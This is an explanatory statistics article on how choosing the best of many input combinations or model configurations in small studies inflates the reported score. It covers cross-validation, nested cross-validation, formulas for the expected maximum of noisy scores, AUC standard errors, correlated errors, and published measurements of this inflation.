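# Testing many input combinations on small samples: how the best score becomes inflated and how to prevent it

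## What an input-combination comparison is, and why its best score is too high

Many prediction models can use several kinds of input. A model that predicts whether a tumour will respond to a drug might use scans, laboratory values, doctors' notes, gene expression (a measurement of how active each gene is in a tissue sample), or a mixture of these. Each kind of input is a *data source*, and any subset of the sources is an *input combination*. In an input-combination comparison, researchers train a model on every combination, score each model, and identify the combination with the highest score. Medical researchers often do this because tests cost money and nobody knows beforehand which ones will help.

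The published score of the winning combination is usually too high. When patients are few, every score contains a fair amount of luck, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. That luck does not carry over to new patients, and the score tends to fall. Statisticians call this effect optimism, selection-induced bias or the winner's curse. A plainer word is *inflation*, defined as the selected model's reported score minus its *true performance*, the score it would get on average over unlimited new cases from the same population.

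### Running the comparison

In an invented study, hospital researchers want to predict who will respond to a treatment, using four data sources (scans, laboratory values, notes and gene expression). Eighty patients have all four sources; 25 responded (positive cases) and 55 did not (negative cases). These 80 patients form the *common case set*, the cases that have every data source, so the researchers can score all 15 possible combinations of sources on the same people.

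A model can fit its training cases almost perfectly and still fail on others, so it has to be scored on cases outside the training data. The cleanest way is to use a *held-out test set*, a group of patients that the researchers use neither for training nor for choosing between models. They score the chosen model on these patients only once. But holding out 20 of the 80 patients would put only about six positives in the test set and reduce the training data by a quarter.

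Small studies therefore tend to use *cross-validation*. The researchers divide the 80 patients into, say, five folds of 16, each with five positives and 11 negatives. They train a model on four folds, use it to predict the fifth, and repeat this for each fold. Every patient then has one *out-of-sample prediction*, made by a model that was not trained on that patient. Comparing 15 combinations this way requires training 75 models. The lung-cancer study *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) used cross-validation because its separate test set was too small for comparing combinations.

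Cross-validation measures a way of building models rather than one finished model, as Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis explain in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* (2018). The model for actual use is trained afterwards on all 80 patients. If more data helps, it will be a little better than the five models behind the score, which were trained on only 64 patients each. So for any single combination, the cross-validation score tends to be slightly too low.

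The score is often accuracy, the share of patients whose outcome the model predicts correctly. Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is more common than the other. In the invented study, a model that predicts "negative" for everybody is right for 55 of the 80 patients, or 69%. Medical papers more often report the *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study has 25 × 55 = 1,375 such pairs. Moving one positive patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom reverses 55 of them and lowers the AUC by 0.04, a large change for one patient.

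### How the candidates multiply

Each source is either in a combination or out of it, so k sources give 2^k possibilities, or 2^k − 1 usable combinations after excluding the empty set. Three sources give 7 combinations, four give 15 (four single sources, six pairs, four triples and the full set), and eleven give 2,047.

In *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained models on every combination of 11 data sources from hospital records. Papers often use "modality" to mean a data source, but here the 11 sources belong to four modalities (tables, time series, text and images). Four of the sources are different numerical summaries of a patient's chest X-rays, so the number of sources can also grow when researchers describe one kind of data in several ways.

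Soenksen and colleagues predicted 12 outcomes. For discharge within 48 hours and death within 48 hours, they tested 2,047 combinations each. The other ten outcomes were chest diagnoses, and for these they left out the radiologists' notes because the diagnosis labels came from those notes. That left ten sources and 1,023 combinations per diagnosis, for a total of 14,324 across all outcomes. They scored each combination on five random splits, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The rarest task, fractures, had 557 samples, so each split had only about 111 test samples for comparing 1,023 combinations. Their main results are averages over many combinations, and averaging over all candidates does not select the ones that scored well by chance.

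Researchers seldom vary only the inputs. A *configuration* is an input combination together with every other choice that varied: the learning algorithm, its settings, and the fusion method, which is the way the sources are merged. Early fusion joins the inputs before modelling, while late fusion joins the predictions of separate models. With three algorithms, the 15 combinations in the invented study become 45 configurations. *Unimodal vs. multimodal deep learning for non-invasive MGMT promoter methylation prediction* (2026), a brain-tumour study, used only four types of MRI image, which allow 11 combinations of two or more. It tested each combination with six different numbers of image slices, with and without a pre-trained starting point, in three viewing planes and with three fusion methods, for a total of 11 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 1,188 models.

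### Why the highest score is too high

A model's score on a limited number of cases is its true performance plus a chance error that depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, write this as g = u + e, where g is the score, u is the true performance and e is the error. The error's typical size, called the *standard error*, grows as the number of cases shrinks.

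When researchers fix one configuration in advance, the error is about as likely to raise its score as to lower it, and it averages out to zero over many repetitions of the study. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on updating clinical models, likewise notes that the validation score of a single fixed model is unbiased, but that the best of many candidates has the highest of many noisy scores.

The researchers then pick the highest of the 15 scores. A combination can score highest because it is good, because its error was favourable, or both. Combinations with unfavourable errors are less likely to be picked, so the winner's error is above zero on average, even though each candidate's error averages zero.

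The proof takes three lines. Let m₁ to mₙ be the scores of n configurations and μ₁ to μₙ their true performances, with each score correct on average. In any one study, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the configuration that is truly best, since that configuration is one of the candidates. Averaging over all the studies that could have happened preserves the relation:

E[max(m₁, …, mₙ)] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₙ)

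In words, the expected maximum of the scores is at least the maximum of the expected scores. The selected configuration cannot be better than the truly best one, so on average its reported score exceeds its own true performance by at least the difference between these two quantities. The two sides are equal only if the truly best configuration gets the top score in every possible sample, which rarely happens when scores are noisy. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the same result for error rates, where lower is better and the lowest error is too low.

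Random guessing is enough to inflate the best score. Suppose two people each guess the result of one fair coin toss at random, so each has a true performance of 50%. In three of the four equally likely outcomes at least one of them is right, so the better of the two scores averages 75%. If 15 people guess ten tosses each, the best of them gets at least seven right in 94% of such contests and at least eight in 57%, but the winner's chance of guessing the eleventh toss is still 50%.

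Trained models show much the same effect when their true accuracies are close. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared copies of one handwritten-digit classifier that differed only in the random seed used for training. True accuracy varied by 1.1 percentage points among eight copies, but most of the best copy's apparent gain was luck.

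In the brain-tumour comparison, the best of 396 early-fusion models had an accuracy of 0.642 on the validation data used to select it and 0.576 on separate test data. Its AUC fell from 0.639 to 0.572. Selection leads us to expect this kind of drop, but some of it may be due to an unusually low test result by chance. The standard deviation on the test data was about 0.025, so the full drop should not be taken as the size of the inflation. In general, the inflation depends mainly on the number of cases, the number of configurations, how similar their errors are, and how far the best configuration outperforms the rest.

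### What cross-validation does and does not prevent

Cross-validation effectively stops a model from getting credit for cases that were in its training data, but it doesn't remove the inflation that comes from picking the best of many scores. The coin guessers had no training data, and their best score was still too high.

For each of the 15 combinations in the invented study, the model that predicts a given patient's outcome was trained on other people, so each prediction is fair. But that patient's outcome is also one of the 80 used to choose the winning combination. If scans plus notes happens to rank her correctly and most other combinations do not, she helps scans plus notes win, and then she counts as a success again in the AUC that the researchers publish for it. The same is true of the other 79 patients. Although no model was trained on the patient whose outcome it predicted, the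 researchers used the same data to choose the combination and to score it.

A separate test set has the same weakness if researchers score every candidate on it. In the spinal-surgery study *Development of a Multimodal Model Combining Imaging and Clinical Data* (2026), the researchers kept the test patients out of all training, feature selection and tuning. They then scored three single-source input sets and their combination on those patients, each with six algorithms, and highlighted the highest AUC in each group. For the combined inputs, the AUCs ranged from 0.902 to 0.939. The combined inputs beat the single sources with all six algorithms, so the case for combining them does not depend on which algorithm is chosen. However, the 0.939 may be too high because it is the best of six scores on the same patients. Tsamardinos and colleagues would call such a set a tuning set, because every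 configuration uses it, and they advise against reporting the winner's score on it as the final model's performance. The standard remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training part.

Statisticians have long known that the best of many scores tends to be too high. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, pointed out that judging a choice made by cross-validation takes a "two-deep" analysis, with a second layer of cross-validation around the first. He used data from 27 satellites to choose among 16 nested sets of variables for describing the Earth's gravity. The winning set of eight variables had an average squared error of 1.17. When he repeated the choice with each satellite left out in turn and tested the result on that satellite, the error was 1.63. The choice changed for only two of the 27 satellites,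 so those two account for the entire rise. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, brought the point to machine learning and argued that picking the maximum of many scores was the common cause of three known faults in learning algorithms, including overfitting.

### An inflated score and a wrong choice

Selecting a combination by noisy scores can cause two distinct problems. The reported score can be too high, which Piironen and Vehtari call selection-induced bias, and the chosen combination may not be the best one available, which they call overfitting in model selection.

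Suppose that in the invented study, scans plus laboratory values has a true AUC of 0.78 and scans plus notes has a true AUC of 0.75. By chance, they score 0.76 and 0.81 in the sample. The researchers choose scans plus notes and report 0.81, which is 0.06 too high. Future patients also get a model whose true AUC is 0.03 lower than that of the model the researchers rejected. If the two combinations had been equally good, either choice would have served patients equally well, but the reported AUC would still have been inflated.

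Viakhirev and colleagues measured both harms for eight configurations of one language model, which differed in their prompts and in how random the model's answers were. They treated the model's results on 4,000 questions from a knowledge and reasoning test as the truth, drew 64 questions at random, chose the configuration with the highest accuracy on those, and repeated this 20,000 times. On average, the winning score was 3.09 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best configuration, and the chosen configuration's true accuracy was 0.44 points below it. The inflation in the sense used here, the gap between the winner's score and its own true accuracy, is therefore the sum, about 3.5 points. They describe the 3.09 points as this gap, but their definition uses the best configuration's true accuracy instead of the winner's.

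On a set of 500 mathematics problems, again with samples of 64, the two figures were much closer, at 1.19 and 0.92. The overstatement was the larger figure in all nine of their model collections when the candidates shared the same 64 items. A reasonable choice of inputs can therefore have a badly inflated score, and showing that a published AUC is too high does not show that the researchers picked the wrong inputs.

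The remedies also differ. A further layer of cross-validation can estimate the selected model's performance without the inflation caused by selection, but *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) warns that it does not prevent the selection of a poor model. The scores do not have to be correct on average to identify the best combination. If every combination scored exactly 0.05 too high, the ranking would still be correct. Errors that differ between combinations distort the ranking, which is why *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) holds that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as freedom from bias. Low variance is hard to achieve with 25 positive patients.

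## Calculating how much inflation to expect

Researchers can estimate the inflation before training any models. They need the standard error of one score, the number of combinations, how strongly the errors are correlated, and how much the combinations differ in true performance. The easiest case to calculate, in which all combinations are equally good and their errors are independent, is also close to the worst case.

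Suppose that N combinations share the same true performance and that their scores vary around it in the bell shape of the normal distribution, with the same standard error s. The winner is then whichever combination has the largest error, so the inflation is the average size of the largest of N errors:

inflation = s × m(N)

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normals, meaning N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All N draws fall below a value x with probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw does. Averaging the maximum over this distribution gives

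m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. The result is 0.56 for two combinations, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.35 for seven, 1.74 for 15, 2.06 for 31 and 3.44 for 2,047. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the values for up to ten options from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, who call the same quantity "expected disappointment".

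Inflation grows slowly as the number of combinations increases, and most of it comes from the first few. A fourth data source raises the number of combinations from 7 to 15 and adds 0.38 standard errors of inflation, and a fifth adds another 0.32.

Many texts replace m(N) with √(2 ln N), which needs no integral. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives s√(2 ln N) as an upper bound for normal errors, which holds even when the errors are not independent. It is a poor estimate, however. For 15 combinations it gives 2.33 instead of 1.74, which is a third too high. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) found it still visibly too high for a million draws (5.26 against 4.86) and urged people to stop using it. Their replacement is Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5615/N), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a normal score and 0.5615 is e^(−γ) (γ is Euler's constant).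 Any spreadsheet can compute it, and for 50 draws it gives 2.28 against a true value of 2.25.

### The standard error of one score

The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n the number of cases. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error for the 80 patients in the invented study is √(0.21/80) = 0.051. The best of 15 equally good, independent combinations would then score about 1.74 × 0.051 = 0.089 too high, so the reported accuracy would be about 79%.

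A simulation in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) provides a check on the formula. Van Hasselt gave 1,000 internet ads the same true click rate, 50%, and showed each to 100 simulated visitors. The standard error is 0.05 and m(1,000) is 3.24, so the highest observed click rate should be about 16 percentage points too high. The simulated overestimate was more than 15 points.

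The AUC needs a longer formula because it averages over pairs of patients, and the pairs overlap. Each positive patient in the invented study appears in 55 of the 1,375 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a true AUC of 0.70 would have a standard error of only 0.012, less than a fifth of the real figure. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the formula that accounts for the overlap:

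s² = [θ(1−θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊n₋)

θ is the true AUC, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both rank above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive ranks above two random negatives. Both depend on the exact distribution of the model's outputs, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly changes with its shape when the two groups are equally large. They therefore use the values for exponential distributions, Q₁ = θ/(2−θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1+θ).

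For θ = 0.70, these are 0.538 and 0.576. With 25 positives and 55 negatives, the three terms in the brackets are 0.21, 1.16 and 4.67, totaling 6.04. Dividing by 1,375 and taking the square root gives s = 0.066. A single combination chosen in advance would therefore score between about 0.57 and 0.83 in 95% of such studies. The best of 15 independent combinations would average 0.70 + 1.74 × 0.066, or about 0.815.

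The standard error depends most on the size of the smaller group. Doubling the negatives to 110 lowers it only from 0.066 to 0.063, while doubling the positives to 50 lowers it to 0.051. A study with 300 patients but only 12 positives is therefore small for this purpose.

Both formulas apply to a fixed model. In cross-validation, the models also vary with which patients are in the training data, so the true standard error can be larger than the formulas give.

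### Errors that move together

The scores of the 15 input combinations are not independent, because the researchers compute them all on the same 80 patients. A patient who responds to treatment for reasons that none of the tests pick up will rank too low under most combinations. The combinations also share sources, with scans appearing in eight of the 15. When the sample happens to contain patients whose responses are easy to predict, nearly all the scores go up.

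Errors in the scores affect which combination wins only if they differ between combinations. When two people guess one coin flip independently, the better of their two scores averages 75%, but if one copies the other, it averages 50% because their scores are always equal.

If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the calculation stays simple. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses a standard decomposition in which each error, measured in standard errors, is the sum of two parts:

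error of combination i = √r × Z₀ + √(1−r) × Zᵢ

Z₀ is one standard normal draw that all the combinations share, and each Zᵢ is a separate, independent draw. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on the choice, and it averages zero over repeated studies. What remains is the maximum of N independent errors, each shrunk by √(1−r):

inflation = s × √(1−r) × m(N)

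Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive results for correlated draws from results for independent draws. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) states that equally correlated estimates have the same selection bias as independent estimates that have a smaller variance.

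With r = 0.7, the multiplier is √(1 − 0.7) = 0.55, and the inflation for the 15 combinations in the invented study falls from 0.115 to 0.063. If all 15 had a true AUC of 0.70, we would expect the best one to score about 0.76.

The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and researchers should estimate their own. This is easy for accuracy, because the correlation between the chance errors in two models' scores equals the correlation between their right and wrong answers on individual patients. Two models that are each right 70% of the time, with r = 0.7, are both right or both wrong on 87% of patients, compared with 58% if they were independent. For the AUC, researchers can repeatedly resample the patients with replacement, recompute all the scores each time, and calculate the correlation between the models' scores across the resamples.

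Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, derive a correlation of 0.36 between leading image classifiers, which had an average accuracy of 75.6% and agreed with one another on 85% of images. Their own equation gives 0.59 for these figures. Since 0.36 is roughly the square of 0.59, they may have squared it by mistake. The classifiers were developed separately, so combinations that share an algorithm and half their inputs could well be more strongly correlated.

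Real correlations vary. Scans plus notes will usually correlate more strongly with scans plus notes plus laboratory values than with gene expression alone. An average r gives a reasonable first estimate, and a simulation can account for the full pattern of correlations.

The table applies the formula to studies in which every combination has a true AUC of 0.70 and 31% of patients are positive, as in the invented study. The last four columns give the inflation for different numbers of combinations.

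| Patients (positives) | Standard error | r | 7 | 15 | 31 | 2,047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (15) | 0.086 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.296 |
| | | 0.7 | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.162 |
| | | 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.093 |
| 80 (25) | 0.066 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.136 | 0.228 |
| | | 0.7 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| | | 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| 160 (50) | 0.047 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.161 |
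| | | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.088 |
| | | 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| 320 (100) | 0.033 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.113 |
| | | 0.7 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| | | 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.036 |

Halving the inflation takes four times as many patients. Cutting the candidates from 31 to four also halves it if the correlation stays the same, and requires no extra patients. Adding near-copies of existing candidates increases the inflation less than adding the same number of distinct ones. For example, if three algorithms turn 15 combinations into 45 configurations, m(N) rises from 1.74 to 2.21, but the inflation grows by a smaller proportion because algorithms that use the same inputs tend to make similar errors.

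Correlation between the scores lowers the average inflation but does not make the winning score reliable. With r = 0.7, the shared part of the error still has a standard deviation of 0.055 in the invented study. A lucky sample of patients can raise all 15 scores by that much, and comparing the scores with each other will not reveal it.

### True differences between the combinations

The calculation so far assumes that every combination is equally good. In practice some sources are useless and some are informative, which lowers the inflation. The winner's error is one of the N errors, so it is at most the largest of them, and it always equals the largest if the combinations are equally good. If they differ, a combination can win with a smaller error because it is truly better. The values in the table are therefore upper limits for the stated standard error and correlation.

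How quickly the inflation falls depends on the gaps in true performance relative to the noise. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with independent errors and a standard error of 1, whose true values were −Δ, 0 and +Δ. Their 2006 paper gave figures that were much too low, and these still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes. The right ones are in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

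| Gap between neighbours (Δ), in standard errors | Inflation, in standard errors | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A gap of one standard error, for which the original paper gave 0.22, still leaves nearly two-thirds of the inflation. The inflation becomes small only when the leader is about two standard errors ahead.

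Multiplying the inflation by √(1−r) is exact only when the combinations are equally good. If they differ, correlation reduces the inflation further, because the gaps between them become larger relative to the noise. Suppose three combinations in the invented study have true AUCs of 0.664, 0.700 and 0.736. With independent errors, the gaps of 0.036 are just over half a standard error, and the inflation is about 0.048. With r = 0.7, the noise that affects the choice shrinks to 0.55 × 0.066 = 0.036, the same size as the gaps, and the inflation is 0.54 × 0.036 = 0.020. That is a 59% reduction, whereas √(1−r) alone would give 45%.

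Van Hasselt's second advertising simulation covers both clear differences and near-ties. He spread the true click rates evenly between 2% and 5% and divided 300,000 visitors among the advertisements. With 30 advertisements, each had 10,000 visitors, and the highest observed rate was the most accurate of the estimates he compared. With 3,000 advertisements, each had only 100 visitors, and the highest observed rate was the least accurate. The range of true rates was the same, but with 3,000 advertisements the noise in each observed rate was ten times as large and many more advertisements were close to the best.

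Researchers do not know the true differences between combinations, only the observed ones, which include noise. If fifteen combinations were equally good, with s = 0.066 and r = 0.7, their AUCs would typically span 0.126 from lowest to highest, for example from about 0.64 to 0.76. A reader could easily mistake that spread for a real ranking. Treating the observed differences as true in the calculation would make the inflation look much smaller than it is.

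Van Hasselt cites proofs from 1968 and 1985 that, for normal and many other distributions, no estimator of the best true performance is correct on average in every situation. He explains that the best true value has a kink wherever two candidates tie, while a reasonable estimator varies smoothly with the data. Any correction will therefore be too strong for some patterns of true performance or too weak for others. When planning a study, it is sensible to calculate the inflation for equally good combinations and for combinations that differ by plausible amounts, and to treat the results as a range.

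### Small samples and scores near 1

The normal approximation is inaccurate when a score is close to its maximum. If researchers score 15 independent combinations on ten patients and each combination has a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.095 and the formula gives an inflation of 0.165. The average best accuracy would then be 106%.

For accuracy, Møllersen and Holsbø give an exact alternative. Let P be the probability that one model makes at most z mistakes on the test cases, which follows from the binomial distribution. The probability that at least one of m independent, equally good models does so is

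1 − (1 − P)^m

In the example, the probability that a single model gets all ten patients right is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. The probability that at least one of 15 models does so is 1 − 0.65¹⁵, or 99.8%. The best accuracy is therefore almost certain to be 100%, and the inflation is 0.10 instead of 0.165. A perfect score on ten patients means little after a search over 15 combinations.

The AUC also has a ceiling of 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that its distribution becomes lopsided as the true value approaches 1, and they adapt a rule of thumb from simple proportions. They calculate how many independent pairs would give the same standard error, θ(1−θ)/s², and multiply by 1−θ to get the expected number of wrongly ranked pairs. The normal approximation is unsafe when this number is below about 5. In the invented study, a true AUC of 0.70 gives 14, which is acceptable. A true AUC of 0.95 gives only 2.4, and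 the inflation formula gives an average best AUC of 1.004 for 15 independent combinations.

Meeting this rule is not enough when there are thousands of combinations, because the best score then depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal curve fits worst. For example, the table entry above for 48 patients and 2,047 independent combinations implies an average best AUC of 0.996, which is not credible.

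Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 independent models, each with a true AUC of 0.90, and scored them on 3,000 cases, of which 51 were positive. The best AUC averaged 0.956, which the normal approximation overestimates. A single model's scores had a 95% range of 0.856 to 0.938, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.021, and with that value the approximation gives 0.968. The exponential shortcut in Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.029 for such unequal groups, which leads to an even higher estimate of 0.994.

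Some bounds do not assume a normal distribution, but they are loose. Aven's 1985 bound, which van Hasselt and Viakhirev et al. both cite, limits the inflation for N equally good combinations to s√(N−1). For 15 combinations that is 3.74 standard errors, more than twice the value for a normal distribution.

A short simulation is more useful. Møllersen and Holsbø draw the model outputs for negative cases from a normal distribution with mean 0 and those for positive cases from one with a higher mean, both with standard deviation 1. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the means, so a true AUC of 0.70 needs d = 0.74. They leave correlated AUCs to future work, because a correlation does not by itself determine how the outputs vary together. The simplest additional assumption is the shared-and-separate split used above, applied to each patient:

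1. For each of the 80 patients, draw one shared number, and one separate number for each of the 15 combinations, all from the standard normal distribution.
2. Form each combination's output for that patient as √c × shared + √(1−c) × separate, and add d if the patient is one of the 25 positives.
3. Compute the 15 AUCs, find the highest, and subtract the true AUC of the combination that achieved it.
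4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the differences.

The constant c sets how similar the models' outputs are, and the researchers can adjust it until the simulated AUCs have the correlation they expect. If the combinations differ in true performance, each gets its own d. If some combinations are scored on fewer patients, the simulation can leave out the same patients for those combinations.

### The best of many classifiers on one test set

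Møllersen and Holsbø study public machine-learning competitions, in which hundreds or thousands of teams submit classifiers (models that assign cases to categories) and the organisers score them on one hidden test set. Other researchers often quote the winning score as the state of the art. Statistically, this is the same as comparing input combinations, but with more candidates and more test cases.

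In the main example, 1,000 independent classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the test set has 3,000 cases. The average best accuracy is 91.73% by the exact formula and 91.78% by the normal approximation. With 100 classifiers the exact figure is 91.35%, and with 5,000 it is 91.96%. The size of the test set matters more. With 1,000 classifiers, the exact figure is 92.94% for 1,000 cases and 90.96% for 10,000.

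An excess of 1.73 percentage points can hide real progress. Suppose somebody develops a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05%, which is at the upper end of the 95% interval for any one of the old ones. It has only a 10% chance of beating the average winning score of 91.73%, so it would probably look worse than the state of the art despite being better.

They then relaxed the unrealistic assumptions that the classifiers were independent and equally accurate. With a correlation of 0.36 between classifiers, the average best accuracy fell to 91.40%. The excess of 1.40 points is close to the 1.38 that √(1−r) predicts. The standard deviation of the best score nearly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.35 points, because correlated classifiers tend to score high or low together. With independent classifiers whose true accuracies were spread evenly from 87.5% to 90%, the average best was 91.30%, and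 with both changes together it was 91.01%. Subtracting 90% from these averages gives the excess over the best classifier's true accuracy. This report measures inflation from the winner's own true accuracy, so the inflation is somewhat larger when the classifiers differ.

Møllersen and Holsbø knew only the observed scores for three real competitions on the platform Kaggle, so they worked backwards from those. They removed the part of the score distribution above a chosen ceiling, treated the rest as the distribution of true performances, and simulated a competition with the full number of teams. They then adjusted the ceiling until the simulated winner's average score matched the real winner's score. The resulting ceiling is their estimate of the best true performance.

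A competition to predict obesity risk had 3,498 teams and 13,840 test cases. The winning accuracy was 91.16%, and the estimated ceiling was 90.62%. The correction is only about half a percentage point, but 1,134 teams scored above the ceiling, so there was little reason in the data to prefer the winner to any of the others.

By contrast, a competition to classify diseases of cassava leaves had a clear leader and no noticeable inflation, even with 3,752 teams. The winner had an accuracy of 91.32% on about 15,000 images and the runner-up had 90.43%, a gap of almost four times the winner's standard error. When Møllersen and Holsbø simulated this competition without any ceiling, the average winning score already matched the real one, so they made no correction.

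The largest correction was for a competition to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in which the winner had an AUC of 0.949. The test set had 7,687 images, but fewer than 2% showed melanomas. The estimated ceiling was 0.8975, about 0.05 lower than the winning score, and about two-thirds of the 3,173 teams in the analysis had scored above it. The simulation treated the teams as independent, although many had trained similar models on the same images. Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge that this makes the correction too large. It is unclear how much too large, because they had no version of the AUC simulation in which the teams' results were correlated.

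## How much inflation experiments have measured

To measure inflation, researchers need to test the chosen model on cases that played no part in selecting it. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, obtained such cases by splitting 32 public datasets in half. Radiomics turns medical scans into hundreds or thousands of numerical features and uses these to train prediction models. The datasets had between 114 and 969 patients each, and a typical half contained about 100.

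Demircioğlu used one half of each dataset to try three methods of ranking the features, six limits on how many to keep (from 1 to 32) and four learning algorithms, which makes 72 configurations before counting the algorithms' own settings. Demircioğlu then took the configuration with the best cross-validated score, retrained it on that whole half and scored it once on the other half, repeating the procedure with ten different splits of each dataset.

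With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the winning model had an average AUC of 0.754 on the half of the patients used to choose it and 0.662 on the other half. The inflation of 0.092 is more than a third of the model's apparent advantage over chance.

| Method of scoring the winner | Reported AUC | AUC on the other half | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.092 |
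| Five-fold, repeated five times | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.062 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.763 | 0.662 | 0.102 |
| Ten-fold, repeated five times | 0.744 | 0.668 | 0.076 |
| Five-fold, with 30% of patients held out | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.002 |
| Nested, five outer and ten inner folds | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.000 |
| Nested, ten outer and five inner folds | 0.667 | 0.662 | 0.005 |

In these rows, ordinary cross-validation still picks the final model and nested cross-validation only supplies the score, so the models were equally good with either method. Their AUC on new patients was 0.662, but ordinary five-fold cross-validation estimated it at 0.754. Holding out 30% of the patients worked about as well as nested cross-validation on average, although the scores varied more from split to split.

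Repeating five-fold cross-validation with five different random divisions of the patients cut the inflation by a third, to 0.062. Some inflation remained because repetition averages out chance effects from how the patients are divided into folds, but not from which patients are in the sample.

The largest inflation in AUC, 0.128, arose in ten-fold cross-validation when Demircioğlu averaged the predictions of the ten models from the folds instead of retraining. The reported score was still 0.763, but the averaged models reached only 0.635 on the other half. Demircioğlu suggests that averaging failed because the ten models make similar errors. That could explain why averaging brought no gain, but hardly why it lowered the AUC by 0.027. Since the extra gap comes from a worse final model, 0.092 and 0.102 are better estimates of the inflation caused by selection alone.

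Averaging worked better when the models came from the outer folds of nested cross-validation, where the chosen configuration can differ between folds. These averaged models had the highest AUCs on new patients, from 0.673 to 0.681, and the nested cross-validation score was slightly lower than the AUC they achieved.

Inflation can look even larger with other metrics. Demircioğlu repeated the comparison with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect classification. With five-fold cross-validation, the winner's coefficient fell from 0.443 to 0.241 on the other half, a drop of about 46%.

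Datasets with fewer patients had more inflation under almost every version of ordinary cross-validation. The number of features, which ranged from about 100 to more than 11,000, made no significant difference. Both findings fit the formula for equally good configurations, which depends on the number of cases but not on the number of features. The formula also fits the size of the measured inflation. For 100 patients, 40 of them positive, and 72 configurations whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it gives an inflation of about 0.096. This is only a rough check, because the correlation is a guess and the true number of configurations was higher.

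### Data with nothing to find

Many earlier experiments used random numbers as inputs because researchers then know the true performance without measuring it. If two classes are equally common, every model has a true error rate of 50% on such data.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 such datasets for each experiment. Each had 40 cases and 6,000 random features, to imitate gene-expression data. They first tuned the one setting of a shrunken centroids classifier, which assigns a case to the class with the more similar average profile. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8%. They also tuned two settings of a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, and its lowest error averaged 41.7%. With both classifiers, the reported error was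 more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets. Individual studies can therefore be very misleading even when the average inflation is small.

Nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2% for shrunken centroids, slightly worse than chance. This may be because Varma and Simon left out one case at a time. Removing one case from two classes of 20 leaves its own class in the minority, which tilts the prediction towards the other class. They attribute the result to training on 39 cases instead of 40, which is less likely because extra training data cannot help when there is nothing to learn. They also tested the support vector machine on data with ten informative features, where the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. In both tests, nesting removed the inflation and instead overestimated the error by a smaller amount.

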